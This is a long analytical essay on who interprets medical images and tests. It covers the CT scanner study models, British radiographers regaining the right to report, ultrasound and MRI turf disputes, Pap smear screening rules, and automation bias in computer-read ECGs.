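Black and colleagues built their model from the same two hospitals it explains. They wrote equations, compared the simulated behaviour with what Barley had seen, and revised the equations. A model built this way ought to reproduce the original cases, so the match shows that the explanation is coherent but does little to show that it is true. A proper test would measure what technicians and clinicians know when a third hospital starts using a scanner, predict which pattern will follow, and check whether it does.

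The guessed starting values also affect the result. If Urban's technologists began at 0.2 instead of 0.1, they would make about 26 percent of the decisions on the first day, more than double the original figure. Lowering the doctors' starting value from 0.5 to 0.3 would have a smaller effect, raising the technologists' share only to about 16 percent. Black and colleagues report that their results for both hospitals still hold when they vary *a*, but nobody measured how much anyone knew.

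Another problem is that the model treats each occupation as uniform. Its figure of 0.3 for Suburban's technologists doesn't match any of the four, and the model cannot represent the experienced pair taking all the difficult scans or training the other two.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that doctors gain no diagnostic knowledge of CT outside the scanning room. Black and colleagues omit courses and conferences because they expect these to work too slowly to matter within 260 days. Yet one of Urban's first two radiologists had prepared by reading the research literature, and the model starts that pair with knowledge of half the procedures. It's odd to count what a doctor learned by reading before the scanner arrived but allow no such learning over the next nine months.

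Suburban's radiologists also kept reading finished scans in their office. Someone who reads CT scans every day for eight months surely learns something about CT, especially if surgeons report back on what they found. A radiologist in the office misses something narrower, such as seeing how a different slice would have settled a doubt. So withdrawal probably slows learning, as the model implies, but is unlikely to stop all learning about diagnosis.

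The doctors' learning equation has a more technical flaw. Black and colleagues say they left out forgetting, but the equation as printed lets knowledge shrink. If each group knew 60 percent of the procedures, the doctors would make only 32 percent of the decisions. Subtracting 60 from 32 gives a negative learning rate, so the doctors would lose skill because technologists were doing the work. That may well happen to real people, but it means part of what looks like slower learning could be forgetting.

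The model also can't show whether patients got better diagnoses. Barley had no data on that, so Black and colleagues assume that doctors who work with CT learn to read it correctly, though they acknowledge research that casts doubt on this. A hospital could score 99 percent and still miss tumours. Black and colleagues also limit their claims to workplaces with a clear hierarchy between two occupations, and leave open what happens when the two are closer in rank or a third is involved.

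I find the first half of the model more convincing than the second. It's easy to believe that people who never get to use a machine don't learn to use it, and that their superiors then trust them with it even less. It's also believable that embarrassment drove Suburban's doctors away, since Barley watched it happen. But the claim that a slight difference in diagnostic knowledge is enough to drive doctors out of the room depends on the shape of a curve that Black and colleagues chose because it fitted Suburban.

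### Did the two hospitals differ as much as Barley thought?

Hunter disputes the difference that these explanations assume, both in the rates at which the two departments decentralised and in the number of phases they went through. Barley had counted two phases at Suburban and four at Urban.

Hunter changed three things in the statistics. First, Hunter applied an arcsine transformation to the proportions of decisions, which Barley had used raw. Statisticians use this transformation because proportions near 50 percent vary more by chance than proportions near 0 or 100. If a scan involves ten decisions and radiologists make half of them on average, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If they make 90 percent on average, it is about 9 points. The transformation evens out this difference, so that a swing in the middle of the range doesn't count for too much.

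The second change was to replace straight lines with power curves. A straight line assumes that control shifts by the same amount every week, while a power curve can drop quickly at first and then level off. Suppose radiologists make 80 percent of the decisions in week 1, 40 percent in week 4 and 20 percent in week 16. All three points lie on one power curve, in which the percentage halves each time the number of weeks quadruples. Straight lines through the same points would show a fall of 13 points a week at first and less than 2 points a week later, which looks like two separate phases. (These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice of curve can create or remove a phase.)

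Third, Hunter used fewer dummy variables in the models that combined the two hospitals. A dummy variable equals 1 during a given period and 0 otherwise, which lets the fitted line change when that period begins. With more dummy variables, an analyst can find more phases, but some of them may be noise.

Each change is reasonable, and the results evidently depend on such choices. But failing to find different rates does not prove that the rates were the same. With only two hospitals and 37 weeks, a real difference could easily go undetected, and using fewer switches makes a real change harder to detect. Two departments can also give up control at the same rate while one starts from a much higher level.

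Hunter's result fits poorly with the simulation by Black and colleagues, in which technologists gain control early at Suburban but gain almost none at Urban until day 105. But the result concerns only the percentages of decisions, and most of the three patterns are based on Barley's observations that Suburban's radiologists hid in their office and Urban's new ones asked for directions. Hunter recommends that researchers state in advance how large a gap they will count as a different outcome. Barley's study had no such threshold, so he and Hunter could look at the same numbers and disagree about whether the hospitals had diverged.

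## Who won the right to interpret X-ray, ultrasound and MRI images?

Whatever happened at the scanner, radiologists at both of Barley's hospitals kept the right to issue the diagnosis. Black and colleagues could reasonably treat that right as fixed over nine months, but it has changed hands over a century. Engineers and photographers once interpreted X-rays, radiologists then won a near-monopoly, and British radiographers have since regained part of the role they lost. With ultrasound and MRI, radiologists also faced rival claims from other doctors.

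### X-rays before radiologists

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and for some years anyone who could get the equipment could use it. According to Flores's (2010) dissertation on the American College of Radiology, *Organizational Responses to Technological Discontinuities*, the early American operators included physicists, electricians, nurses, photographers and sideshow exhibitors. Most physicians couldn't read the pictures, so the people who made them often also interpreted them.

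Physicians who took up X-rays had a better chance than photographers of learning from their mistakes. Early radiologists compared their reading of a picture with what a surgeon or an autopsy later revealed, and adjusted their readings accordingly. A studio photographer probably seldom heard how a case turned out.

At first, radiologists in many hospitals only took the pictures, and physicians and surgeons interpreted them in the light of their own findings, as Mody (2008) recalled in *Editorial, The Practice of Radiology, Ethical Considerations*, first published in an Indian journal in 1954. Radiologists therefore had to establish their claim to interpret images against other doctors as well as laymen, and good written reports helped them do it. *Radiology reporting* describes how the Michigan radiologist Preston Hickey proposed in 1922 that the American Roentgen Ray Society ask every applicant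 for 100 reports and admit only those whose reports were clear and useful for diagnosis.

American radiologists founded the College in 1923, partly because they resented hospitals treating them as employees rather than as physicians. In the 1930s it helped create a national board whose examination made radiology a formal specialty. It also set up a registry of trained technologists and shaped their curriculum. Flores points out that this control let radiologists stop the certified programmes from teaching technologists to read X-rays.

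### The British ban

British radiographers had a professional body from 1920, but they didn't control it. *The Society of Radiographers* (1921), a notice announcing the new body, lists a council of six medical members, six electrical members and six radiographers.

Some radiographers at the time sent their findings straight to the doctor who had requested the X-ray. They had done so satisfactorily for years, according to Price (2006), in *Developing Practice in Radiography and Diagnostic Imaging*. Radiologists questioned the radiographers' competence. They also wanted consultant status within medicine and strongly emphasized how they differed from radiographers. Claiming that reading X-rays required a medical specialist would have been awkward while electricians were also reading them.

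Between 1923 and 1925, the General Medical Council and the British Medical Association pressed the Society of Radiographers to bar radiographers from reporting on images, as Lockwood, Burton and colleagues (2023) recount in *Assessing the barriers and enablers to the implementation of the diagnostic radiographer*. The Society needed the Board of Trade to approve its new articles, and the Board would not accept wording that let radiographers report even under a radiologist's supervision. The Society gave way, and non-medical members who defied the ban faced expulsion, according to its *Welcome to 2020 and the Society's 100th year* (2020).

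Price is a radiographer and a former president of the Society, so his account may favour the losing side. Some of the lay operators were surely bad at reading X-rays, but so were plenty of doctors, and the ban covered all radiographers, whatever their skill. In an earlier article, *Radiographer reporting* (2001), Price concluded that the ban set the direction of the occupation for 70 years. By 1944 a radiographer named Furby could write that a radiographer's main function was to be of the utmost service to the radiologist.

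### Red dots and written reports

Radiologists eventually had more films than they could read. The number of radiologists in Britain doubled between 1970 and 1990, but their total workload tripled, so each had about 50% more work. They were also spending between a fifth and a third of their time on interventional radiology, in which a doctor uses live images to guide instruments through the body.

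In a national survey published in 1991, only 16 percent of consultant radiologists said that all films got a report, and a third said that at least one film in ten never did. Only 45 percent of the consultants replied, and those with the worst backlogs may have been the most likely to reply, but a backlog clearly existed.

When nobody had written a report on an X-ray, the emergency doctor who ordered it had to rely on their own reading. From 1984, radiographers at two hospitals in the London area helped by sticking a coloured paper dot on any film that looked abnormal. With this "red dot", radiographers shared some of their diagnostic knowledge without claiming formal authority. They signalled that the doctor should look again but didn't specify what was wrong, and the doctor could ignore the dot. By 1991, a quarter of major casualty departments had a similar system.

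Researchers next tested whether radiographers could do more than flag abnormal films. In 1991, Renwick and colleagues asked radiographers to sort emergency films into four groups: normal, abnormal, insignificantly abnormal, and needing further advice. The radiographers called too many normal films abnormal, and the researchers concluded that they were not accurate enough to take on a larger role. But critics quickly pointed out that the radiographers had received no training for the task, and Renwick agreed that they should get some.

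In Leeds, where about a quarter of plain films went unreported, four radiographers trained to report on X-rays, including those of the chest and abdomen. The Department of Health helped pay for the project, and the Royal College of Radiologists sat on its steering group after years of opposing reports by anyone but doctors. At about the same time, Loughran trained radiographers in his own department to report fractures, and their accuracy was comparable with that recorded for consultant radiologists. The College of Radiographers changed its code of conduct to permit written reports and accredited the first postgraduate courses. The number of NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) where radiographers reported emergency X-rays rose from four in 1995 to 32 in 1999 (Brealey, 2003, *An Evaluation of Radiographer Plain Radiograph Reporting*).

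Later tests had similar results to Loughran's. Selected radiographers with suitable training reported skeletal X-rays, chest X-rays and several kinds of MRI scan about as well as the average consultant radiologist who did not specialise in that area.

Studies usually measure radiographers' accuracy by their agreement with a radiologist, which builds in a bias. In *Radiographers and radiologists reporting plain radiograph requests from accident and emergency*, two trained radiographers and a group of eight consultants reported on 400 emergency X-rays and 400 requested by family doctors. An independent consultant then judged whether their reports agreed with those of a reference radiologist. This method counts it as an error if a radiographer spots a fracture that the reference radiologist missed, and counts a mistake as correct if the reference radiologist made it too. The study also tested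 only two radiographers, both selected for training, so it can't show how well a typical radiographer would do on a busy night.

The wider literature is large but not very rigorous. Lockwood and colleagues collected 241 publications on radiographers' reporting of bone and joint X-rays in England, including five randomised trials and 47 expert commentaries. There is still a case for letting radiographers report these X-rays even if they don't match the best consultant, because many of the films would otherwise have been reported late or not at all. Trained radiographers have also proved more accurate than emergency staff at reading limb X-rays.

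### Britain and Australia today

Radiographers now interpret images in much of British practice. The Society of Radiographers' *The role of the radiography workforce in image interpretation* distinguishes a first-line interpretation, which diagnostic radiographers make to help with the patient's immediate care, from a definitive report, which requires approved postgraduate training. A national benchmarking exercise in 2017 found that radiographers and sonographers (who perform ultrasound scans) produced 35 percent of imaging reports in the United Kingdom. The Society and the British Institute of Radiology, with which it affiliated a few years after the ban, now both call radiographer reporting a vital part of the service.

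Australia has taken a different approach. In 2018 the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists strongly opposed letting radiographers report in place of radiologists, arguing that Australia had enough radiologists. *What place for radiographers* quotes that statement but argues that New Zealand, at least, did not have enough in 2024.

The claim about Australia is also open to question. *Reducing risk in the emergency department* cites a review of emergency X-rays at one large Queensland hospital between 2011 and 2014, which found 238,453 that never received a definitive report from a radiologist. In 2011–12 the share with such a report fell as low as 42 percent. Figures from one hospital can't show whether Australia had enough radiologists. There may have been enough elsewhere who would not or could not take the work, but they did not help this hospital's patients.

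Australian radiographers have instead promoted "preliminary image evaluation", in which the radiographer alerts the treating doctor to an important finding before the radiologist reports. In *The evolution of radiographers interpreting radiographs in Australia and New Zealand*, Neep and Murphy (2024) see growing international agreement that such alerts reduce the risk to patients from late reports. These alerts carry more information than a red dot, but the radiologist still writes the report.

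### Ultrasound: when the picture depends on the operator

An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body, and the machine builds a picture from the echoes. The picture depends heavily on where the operator points the probe, because ultrasound has no fixed view like the standard chest X-ray. A scan lasts several minutes, and the operator usually saves only a small part of what appears on the screen.

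Suppose a woman has pain under her right ribs. The sonographer sweeps the probe across the gallbladder and sees a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it. She rolls the patient onto her side, sees the spot move, and saves two pictures of what is almost certainly a gallstone. A sonographer who didn't recognise the spot might instead save two clear pictures of the healthy end of the gallbladder, and a radiologist looking at them later would have no way of knowing that anything was missing. With a chest X-ray, by contrast, a radiologist can usually tell from the image that it was done badly.

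No single specialty won control of ultrasound. By the early 1970s radiologists, cardiologists, neurologists and neurosurgeons were all using it. Obstetricians had a particular reason to want it, because it was safer than X-rays in pregnancy and let them depend less on radiologists. Flores reports that the average number of ultrasound machines per hospital rose from 1.6 to 6.1 by 1980, and suggests that competition between specialties probably helped sales.

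Most of these doctors still needed someone to do the scanning, and countries have divided the work between doctors and sonographers differently. In the United States, the sonographer usually scans, saves the images and notes preliminary findings, and a physician interprets the images and signs the report. In Britain, the College of Radiographers changed its rules in 1978 so that radiographers could report ultrasound examinations themselves, well over a decade before they were allowed to write reports on plain X-rays. By the 1980s, according to Price, they were giving results to patients and sending doctors reports that included interpretation as well as measurements.

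The College moved cautiously at first. Its 1988 code, as quoted by Lockwood and colleagues, said that "a radiographer may provide a description of images, measurements and numerical data". But it is hard to describe an ultrasound image without diagnosing. If a sonographer writes "mobile 9 mm echo with shadow, within the gallbladder", the doctor has little to add.

American sonographers therefore have more influence over the diagnosis than you would think from who signs the report. The physician can correct a misreading of a saved image and rescan the patient if something looks odd, but cannot easily catch a stone that the sonographer passed over. When a British sonographer reports alone, her formal authority matches the work she did, but nobody routinely checks the images again. Speeding up the physician's check would save an American hospital some money without making the sonographer less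 important.

### MRI and the joke about "No More Radiologists"

Radiologists had better reason to worry about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio waves to image the body, so experience with X-rays did not prepare them for its physics. The technique began in chemistry and physics laboratories as nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), and Flores repeats a joke from the early days that the letters stood for "No More Radiologists".

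Most of the people who first mastered MRI were not radiologists. Raymond Damadian, a research physician, showed in 1971 that NMR readings from rat tumours differed from those of normal tissue. He tested tissue he had removed from the animals, so NMR then looked more like a rival to the pathologist's microscope than to an X-ray department. In 1973 Paul Lauterbur, a chemist, published a way to turn NMR signals into pictures. By 1978 teams in Britain and the United States had scanned a wrist, a finger, a chest, an abdomen and a head. One of the American teams, in San Francisco, included a professor of radiology, but it had started late.

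Radiologists nevertheless ended up interpreting most of the images. Flores credits the American College of Radiology, which he says watched the new technique closely and tried to influence how its members and other organisations understood it. He calls part of this effort "normalization", which roughly means making a strange machine seem an ordinary part of radiology. He concludes that institutional skill mattered more than technical or economic skill.

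The College had used such skills for decades. It had persuaded the American Medical Association to threaten hospitals that treated physicians unethically with the loss of their approval to train young doctors. It had also negotiated an agreement with the American Hospital Association that recognised the radiologist as director of a separate clinical department.

Flores studied only one organisation, and picked it because it had succeeded, so he can't show that radiologists would have lost MRI without it. His own history suggests that installing MRI magnets next to CT scanners may have looked like the obvious choice whatever the College did. General Electric, Siemens and Philips had all begun work on MRI by the end of the 1970s. They already made medical imaging equipment and sold it to many radiology departments, which had staff to run large scanners and a steady supply of referred patients.

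Radiologists still had to show that they could read the images better than anyone else. *Doing distinctions* (Burri, 2008) examines how they did this, drawing on interviews, documents and fieldwork in radiology departments and MRI centres in Europe and the United States. Burri argues that MRI and other new imaging techniques forced radiologists to renegotiate their claim to visual expertise, and that they responded with *boundary work*, the effort to mark off who counts as an expert. They were also competing for what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called symbolic capital, prestige that others in the field recognise.

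According to Burri, scanners and images helped radiologists in this contest as well as in diagnosis. A radiologist who finds a subtle tear on a knee MRI helps the patient and also shows the surgeon why the hospital needs radiologists. Fieldwork can document this behavior, but it can't easily measure how much work radiologists would have lost without it.

Technologists ran the MRI scanners, as they had with CT, but they played little part in the contest over who would interpret the images. The competitors were all doctors or scientists. In Britain, some radiographers later won the right to report certain MRI scans through the same training and negotiation as with X-rays.

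### Did computers make technologists less skilled?

New machines may not have benefited technologists. In *Radiologic Technologists*, a sociology dissertation from the University of California, Donahue (1995) argued that increasingly sophisticated equipment, including CT, MRI and ultrasound, was in some respects degrading technologists' skills and leaving some of them alienated from their work. She also set out the opposing theory, that machines take over the repetitive tasks and leave people with the more demanding ones.

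Examples that support Donahue are easy to find. Technologists once had to judge the exposure for a large patient from experience, but a modern X-ray machine can cut off the exposure automatically. On many scanners, someone can choose "routine abdomen" from a menu and get a decent result. In such cases the job requires less skill, so new technologists may never learn what older ones had to.

But technologists can lose one skill and gain another. A technologist who no longer calculates exposures may now have to decide whether a patient with a metal implant can safely enter an MRI scanner, a question that never arose with X-rays. Donahue's argument fits ultrasound particularly poorly, since the operator's judgement largely determines the image.

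Around 1991, some officials in Britain's Department of Health and regional health authorities wanted to bring in "imaging technicians", who would do radiography without needing state registration. The College of Radiographers opposed this and pushed for degree-level entry to the profession. Price, who took part in the campaign for degrees, reports that degrees spread quickly and the technicians were never introduced. The equipment was the same under either plan, so it can't alone account for the outcome.

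More recent evidence doesn't suggest that most technologists feel alienated. In the European survey by Cornacchione and colleagues, 57 percent of radiographers said they would choose the profession again, though a sizeable 22 percent said they would not. The survey drew heavily on Britain, where radiographers have unusually good prospects, so it can't show how Donahue's American technologists felt in the 1990s.

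### Why some gains lasted

Training was necessary for the British revival, but it doesn't guarantee that technical staff will be allowed to use what they know. Radiographers with years of experience lost the right to report in the 1920s. According to Baird's *Improving the delivery of health care to patients* (2018), Australia led the world in raising the education required to become a radiographer, but then fell behind in giving radiographers a formal part in interpretation. Even in Britain, Price found that much of the training employers provided for extended roles was unaccredited, and that courses for similar roles varied considerably in length.

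A shortage of radiologists explains the timing better, but only in part. Radiographers began reporting again when films were piling up, and Britain still has the shortage. *Beauty Is in the AI of the Beholder* (Rainey, O'Regan and colleagues, 2021) cites a Royal College of Radiologists estimate that the NHS had 33 percent fewer radiologists than it needed. But the shortage was already chronic in 1971, when Swinburne proposed that radiographers should help to interpret films, and more than twenty years passed before anyone put his ideas into practice. The Queensland hospital's enormous backlog also didn't lead the radiologists' college to accept radiographers' reports.

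Payment probably matters too, though it is harder to test. A doctor who is paid for each interpretation loses money whenever a technologist writes the report instead. American radiologists considered billing important enough to include in their agreement with the hospitals, which said that the technical and professional parts of their service should not be billed separately. NHS consultants mostly earn salaries, so they lose little when a radiographer reports a wrist X-ray, and the hospital may save money. Health Education England's *Report on Impact of Advanced and Consultant Practice Roles within Radiography* (2023) lists lower spending on outside reporting firms among the savings from such roles. But consultants were salaried for decades before radiographers regained any reporting work, so salaries alone can't have been enough.

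That leaves formal rules, which changed at each turning point in Britain. They barred radiographers from reporting in the 1920s, allowed it for ultrasound in 1978 and restored it for plain films in the 1990s. The role reversals at Suburban had no formal backing, so a new group of radiologists could have ended them by not asking the technologists for help. A radiographer with a recognised qualification and written permission to report depends less on the goodwill of individual doctors.

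But the rules depended on what radiologists would accept. Radiologists opposed reporting by radiographers in the 1920s and got it banned, and many supported its revival in the 1990s. The managers Price interviewed thought new roles were unlikely to succeed without radiologists' support, even where radiographers were keen. Most plausibly, the shortage gave British radiologists a reason to share the work, training gave them some confidence in radiographers, and the new rules made the arrangement hard to reverse. *Diagnostic radiographer advanced clinical practice in the United Kingdom* found radiographers reporting independently across several kinds of imaging, but in roles that had developed ad hoc over several decades. The practice remains patchy, and some NHS trusts have employed no reporting radiographers.

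## What do cell screening and computer-read heart tracings show about checking delegated work?

British radiographers waited about seventy years to regain the right to report X-rays. Pathologists, the physicians who diagnose disease from cells and tissue, gave some of their technical staff a similar right much sooner because they had no time for the work. Since the 1950s, these cytotechnologists have screened Pap smears, samples of cells from the cervix, for early signs of cancer. Computers took over the first reading of the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

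A physician remained responsible in both cases, but the checks on the first reader differ greatly. American law limits how many slides a cytotechnologist may read in a day, makes laboratories reread some slides, and requires a yearly test. With ECGs, hospitals have relied largely on doctors to notice the computer's errors.

### Who may call a smear normal

For a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse scrapes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist moves the slide under a microscope, one field of view at a time, looking for cells of abnormal shape or size. A slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and sometimes only a few are abnormal. Casper and Clarke (1998), in *Making the Pap Smear into the 'Right Tool' for the Job*, quote an expert who thought a careful reading took at least five minutes. After some 25 years of reading slides, George Papanicolaou, for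 whom the test is named, still spent over half an hour on difficult ones.

Pathologists at first resisted the test because they would have had to search a great many normal slides to find one positive case. In 1956 Emerson Day, an advocate of screening, proposed that technicians do 90 percent of the screening without a pathologist. Ruth Graham, a leading figure in laboratory work, wrote the same year that a negative diagnosis was "the entire responsibility" of the technician. Decades later, most smears still never reached a pathologist, according to CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists.

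Cytotechnologists therefore have formal authority that the CT technologists at Suburban never got, but it has done little for their standing. Casper and Clarke describe a poorly paid and mostly female workforce with a lot of responsibility and hardly any autonomy.

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, limit this authority. A cytotechnologist can call a smear negative, but a "technical supervisor", in practice a pathologist, must confirm any grade of precancer or cancer and sign the report. The same applies to "reactive" changes, which are usually a harmless response to irritation or infection. The pathologist must also review all samples from other parts of the body, including those the cytotechnologist considers negative.

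Under this arrangement, false alarms are checked again but missed cancers usually aren't, so the legal safeguards focus on smears that someone has called normal.

### The "Pap mills"

In the 1980s some American laboratories, which critics called "Pap mills", offered to read smears at bargain rates. Their technicians often read 200 or more slides a day, although the American Society of Cytotechnology recommended no more than 90. The laboratories paid technicians by the slide, and some took slides home. Casper and Clarke link these practices to missed cancers, some of them fatal.

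*The Wall Street Journal* exposed the problem in 1987, and Congress held hearings the next spring. The newspaper blamed excessive workloads, a lack of quality control and poorly educated staff, according to *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009) by CMS, the agency that enforces the resulting law.

While California was considering its own law, one laboratory there looked for errors, as some of its competitors did not, by having a supervisor recheck a tenth of each technician's normal slides. It told the Los Angeles Times, for *Pap Smears*, that 5 to 6 percent of slides first read as normal were wrong. A few years later, *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the CDC, the federal public health agency, found that under 1 percent of rechecked slides usually showed precancer or cancer. The California laboratory's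 figure may be higher because it also counted milder disagreements as errors.

### Limits and second looks

The federal limit is 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. An eight-hour day at that limit allows 4.8 minutes a slide, slightly less than the five minutes that Casper and Clarke's expert considered the minimum for a careful reading. Under the eCFR, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. The technical supervisor must set a limit for each person, based on how well that person reads slides, and review it at least every six months. New York is stricter. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), a set of draft state standards, would allow at most 80 cervical slides a day, or six minutes each over eight hours.

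Laboratories must also recheck at least 10 percent of the cases that cytotechnologists call negative before sending out the results. They choose these cases at random but must include some from women at higher risk. A pathologist or an experienced cytotechnologist can do the recheck.

Rechecking lets a laboratory estimate its false-negative rate, the share of abnormal slides that it calls normal:

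False-negative rate = missed cases / (missed cases + detected cases)

In the CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000. It then rechecks the other 980 and finds five more, so it had missed 5 of 25 abnormal slides, or 20 percent. The CDC thought a miss rate above 20 percent might indicate a problem, and that manual screening could achieve about 5 percent at best.

A 10 percent sample does much less for the individual patient. Suppose a cytotechnologist who misses 20 percent of abnormal slides reads 10,000 slides in six months and misses 50 abnormal ones. Rechecking a random tenth of the negatives would catch about five of these, and the other 45 women would get the wrong result. For a colleague who missed half as many, the recheck would catch two or three. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, so the six-monthly review can identify a very poor reader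 but can't reliably identify a mediocre one.

Two further checks use what doctors learn later. Laboratories must compare reports of serious abnormalities with any biopsy results they hold, and find the cause of any disagreement. When a woman turns out to have high-grade precancer or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine her smears from the previous five years that were read as normal. Through these checks, smear readers learn how cases turned out, which early X-ray photographers seldom did.

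Rereading a slide can't find a lesion whose cells never reached it, just as a radiologist can't find a gallstone that the sonographer didn't record. The main protection against both kinds of miss is to repeat the test. The CDC calculated that if a laboratory misses a quarter of lesions each time, three yearly smears would all miss the same lesion only 1.6 percent of the time. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is optimistic, since a small lesion in an awkward place may well escape detection every time.

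### Testing the reader

American law also requires everyone who reads cervical smears, including pathologists, to take a yearly test, described in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*. Each reader has two hours to examine ten slides and must score at least 90 percent. Anyone who fails takes another ten-slide test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain the reader and have someone re-examine all of the reader's cervical slides until the reader passes a 20-slide test. A reader who fails that test must immediately stop reading cervical smears, and can resume only after completing 35 hours of further education and passing another test.

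The government first proposed to score pathologists and cytotechnologists the same way. Some commenters objected that the two do different jobs, and the final rules score them differently. The table shows the points for one slide in a ten-slide test, where a correct answer earns 10.

| Mistake | Cytotechnologist | Pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Calls high-grade precancer or cancer normal | −5 | −5 |
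| Calls low-grade precancer normal | 0 | 0 |
| Calls a normal slide precancerous | 5 | 0 |
| Calls high-grade precancer low-grade | 10 | 5 |

On the test, a cytotechnologist loses no points for confusing the two grades of precancer and only half a slide's points for a false alarm, because at work a pathologist would look at the slide in either case. But anyone who calls a cancer normal can score at most 85, which is a failing score.

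Under the eCFR, pathologists who normally see only slides that a cytotechnologist has already examined can also take the test on slides that a cytotechnologist in their laboratory has screened. This is fair because it resembles their job, but a pathologist could pass every year without showing any ability to find the abnormal cells unaided.

Ten slides are also too few to judge anyone precisely. Each set must contain at least one high-grade slide, but may contain only one or two. With two, a reader who misses a fifth of such lesions would get both right 64 percent of the time, while a reader who misses one in twenty would still fail about one year in ten. When the CDC reviewed the matter in the late 1990s, nobody had established whether yearly tests could identify poor readers.

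Few people were taking the federal test by then. Congress had passed the law in 1988, but in November 1997 only Maryland had an approved testing programme. Many laboratories and professional bodies had objected to the cost and difficulty of sending glass slides around the country.

Consumer groups complained instead that the test was too easy. They sued in 1993, pointing out that it allowed 12 minutes a slide, while the workload rules allowed less than five, and that Congress had wanted testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. A judge agreed, and the government proposed cutting the time for ten slides to 45 minutes. Nearly all of the roughly 760 public comments opposed the change. An appeals court then let the government justify its original rule, and the two-hour limit stayed. A pass therefore shows that someone can read ten slides at an unhurried pace, but it is weak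 evidence of how well they would read their ninetieth slide on a busy day.

In 2009 CMS proposed less frequent tests with more slides, which would have made each result more reliable. The regulations in force in August 2026 still specify ten slides a year.

### When software does the searching

Researchers had hoped to automate smear reading since the 1950s, but in 1989 a council of the American Medical Association concluded that no practical method existed. The first approvals came in the mid-1990s, and In Vivo (1996), a trade publication, reported on two systems with limited uses. Papnet, designed for use alongside conventional screening, picked out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells on a slide and enlarged them for a person to examine. Laboratories could use the other system to choose which slides to recheck.

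With later systems, the machine examines the slide first and directs the cytotechnologist to particular parts of it. The 100-slide limit was based on people examining whole slides, so these slides have to be counted differently. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected fields and sees nothing wrong, and as one and a half if something looks abnormal and the whole slide needs examining. A cytotechnologist who saw nothing suspicious all day could therefore get through 200 slides, as many as in the Pap mills, though looking at much less of each. Because finding something triples the count, the rule might slightly tempt a cytotechnologist to let a doubtful cell pass near the end of a shift.

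The newest version, Hologic's Genius system, uses AI. It photographs the whole slide, and an algorithm selects cells for a gallery on a screen. According to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, a cytotechnologist or pathologist then interprets the gallery. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the system, Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI-Powered Digital Cytology Platform for Cervical Cancer* reported that Genius reduced false negatives for high-grade and more severe lesions by 28 percent compared with a microscope. If people using microscopes missed ten such lesions in a hundred, people using Genius would miss about seven.

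Cytotechnologists who use the gallery are now in roughly the position pathologists were in before, judging cells that someone or something else has found. They are supposed to go back to the glass slide if they are uncertain. But if the algorithm leaves out the abnormal cells, the cells in the gallery may all look healthy, and the cytotechnologists will have no reason for doubt.

The old safeguards still apply. Hologic (2024) tells the technical supervisor to set an individual workload limit for each user, much as the federal rules do. The yearly test also still uses glass slides, although CMS proposed allowing digital images in 2009. This happens to be rather useful, because cytotechnologists must show that they can still read a slide without the algorithm, although the test doesn't measure how well they work with it. Hologic's *Genius® Cervical AI* describes the system as the only FDA-cleared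 digital cytology system, but it is unclear how many laboratories had adopted it by 2026.

### A diagnosis at the top of the page

ECGs were much easier to automate. A standard recording consists of twelve traces of voltage over time, and many diagnoses depend on measuring the height, width and spacing of the waves. Researchers began writing programs to do this around 1960, at first for large central computers. Manufacturers later built the software into the recording machine, which could print a suggested diagnosis on the tracing within seconds. The diagnosis was usually already at the top of the sheet when a doctor picked it up.

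The review *Golden Standard or Obsolete Method?* notes that computers can analyse all the traces together over the full length of a recording, which a person can't do by eye in a reasonable time. The physician's job is to *over-read*, which means checking the printed interpretation against the tracing and correcting it where necessary. This is a case check, and it works only if the physician can read an ECG.

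Many clinicians can't read ECGs reliably. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* summarises a 2020 meta-analysis by Cook and colleagues, in which the accuracy of ECG reading ranged from 4 to 95 percent. Median accuracy was 42 percent for medical students, 55.8 percent for residents (doctors in specialist training), 68.5 percent for practising physicians outside cardiology and 74.9 percent for cardiologists. The range is so wide partly because some studies used much harder tracings than others, so the medians are only a rough guide to how the groups compare.

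Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti tested the effect of the computer's printed reading in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003). Internal medicine residents read some ECGs with the printed reading and some without, in randomised order, and the researchers compared their findings with those of cardiologists. Overall, the printed reading raised the residents' accuracy slightly, from 48.9 to 55.4 percent.

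The average combines two opposite results. Seeing the computer's answer raised the residents' accuracy from 53.1 to 68.1 percent when the answer was right, but their accuracy fell from 56.7 to 48.3 percent when it was wrong, though that drop was small enough to be chance. The clearest sign of automation bias was that residents made the same mistake as the computer 67.7 percent of the time when they saw its answer, compared with 34.6 percent when they didn't. They presumably shared some mistakes even without seeing the answer because some tracings would mislead anyone.

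That was a laboratory exercise with 2001 software, but later evidence from ordinary practice also shows doctors failing to correct software errors. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 primary care patients in a Swedish region whose ECG software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong for 89 patients, and physicians left 36 of those errors uncorrected. Twelve patients received blood thinners they didn't need.

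Over-reading reduced wrong diagnoses from 9 percent of these patients to about 4 percent. It's understandable that doctors would trust a program that was right 91 percent of the time when it made this diagnosis. The study covered only one program. It also included only patients in whom the program had reported a problem, so it can't show how often the software missed a rhythm disorder or whether the doctors caught those misses.

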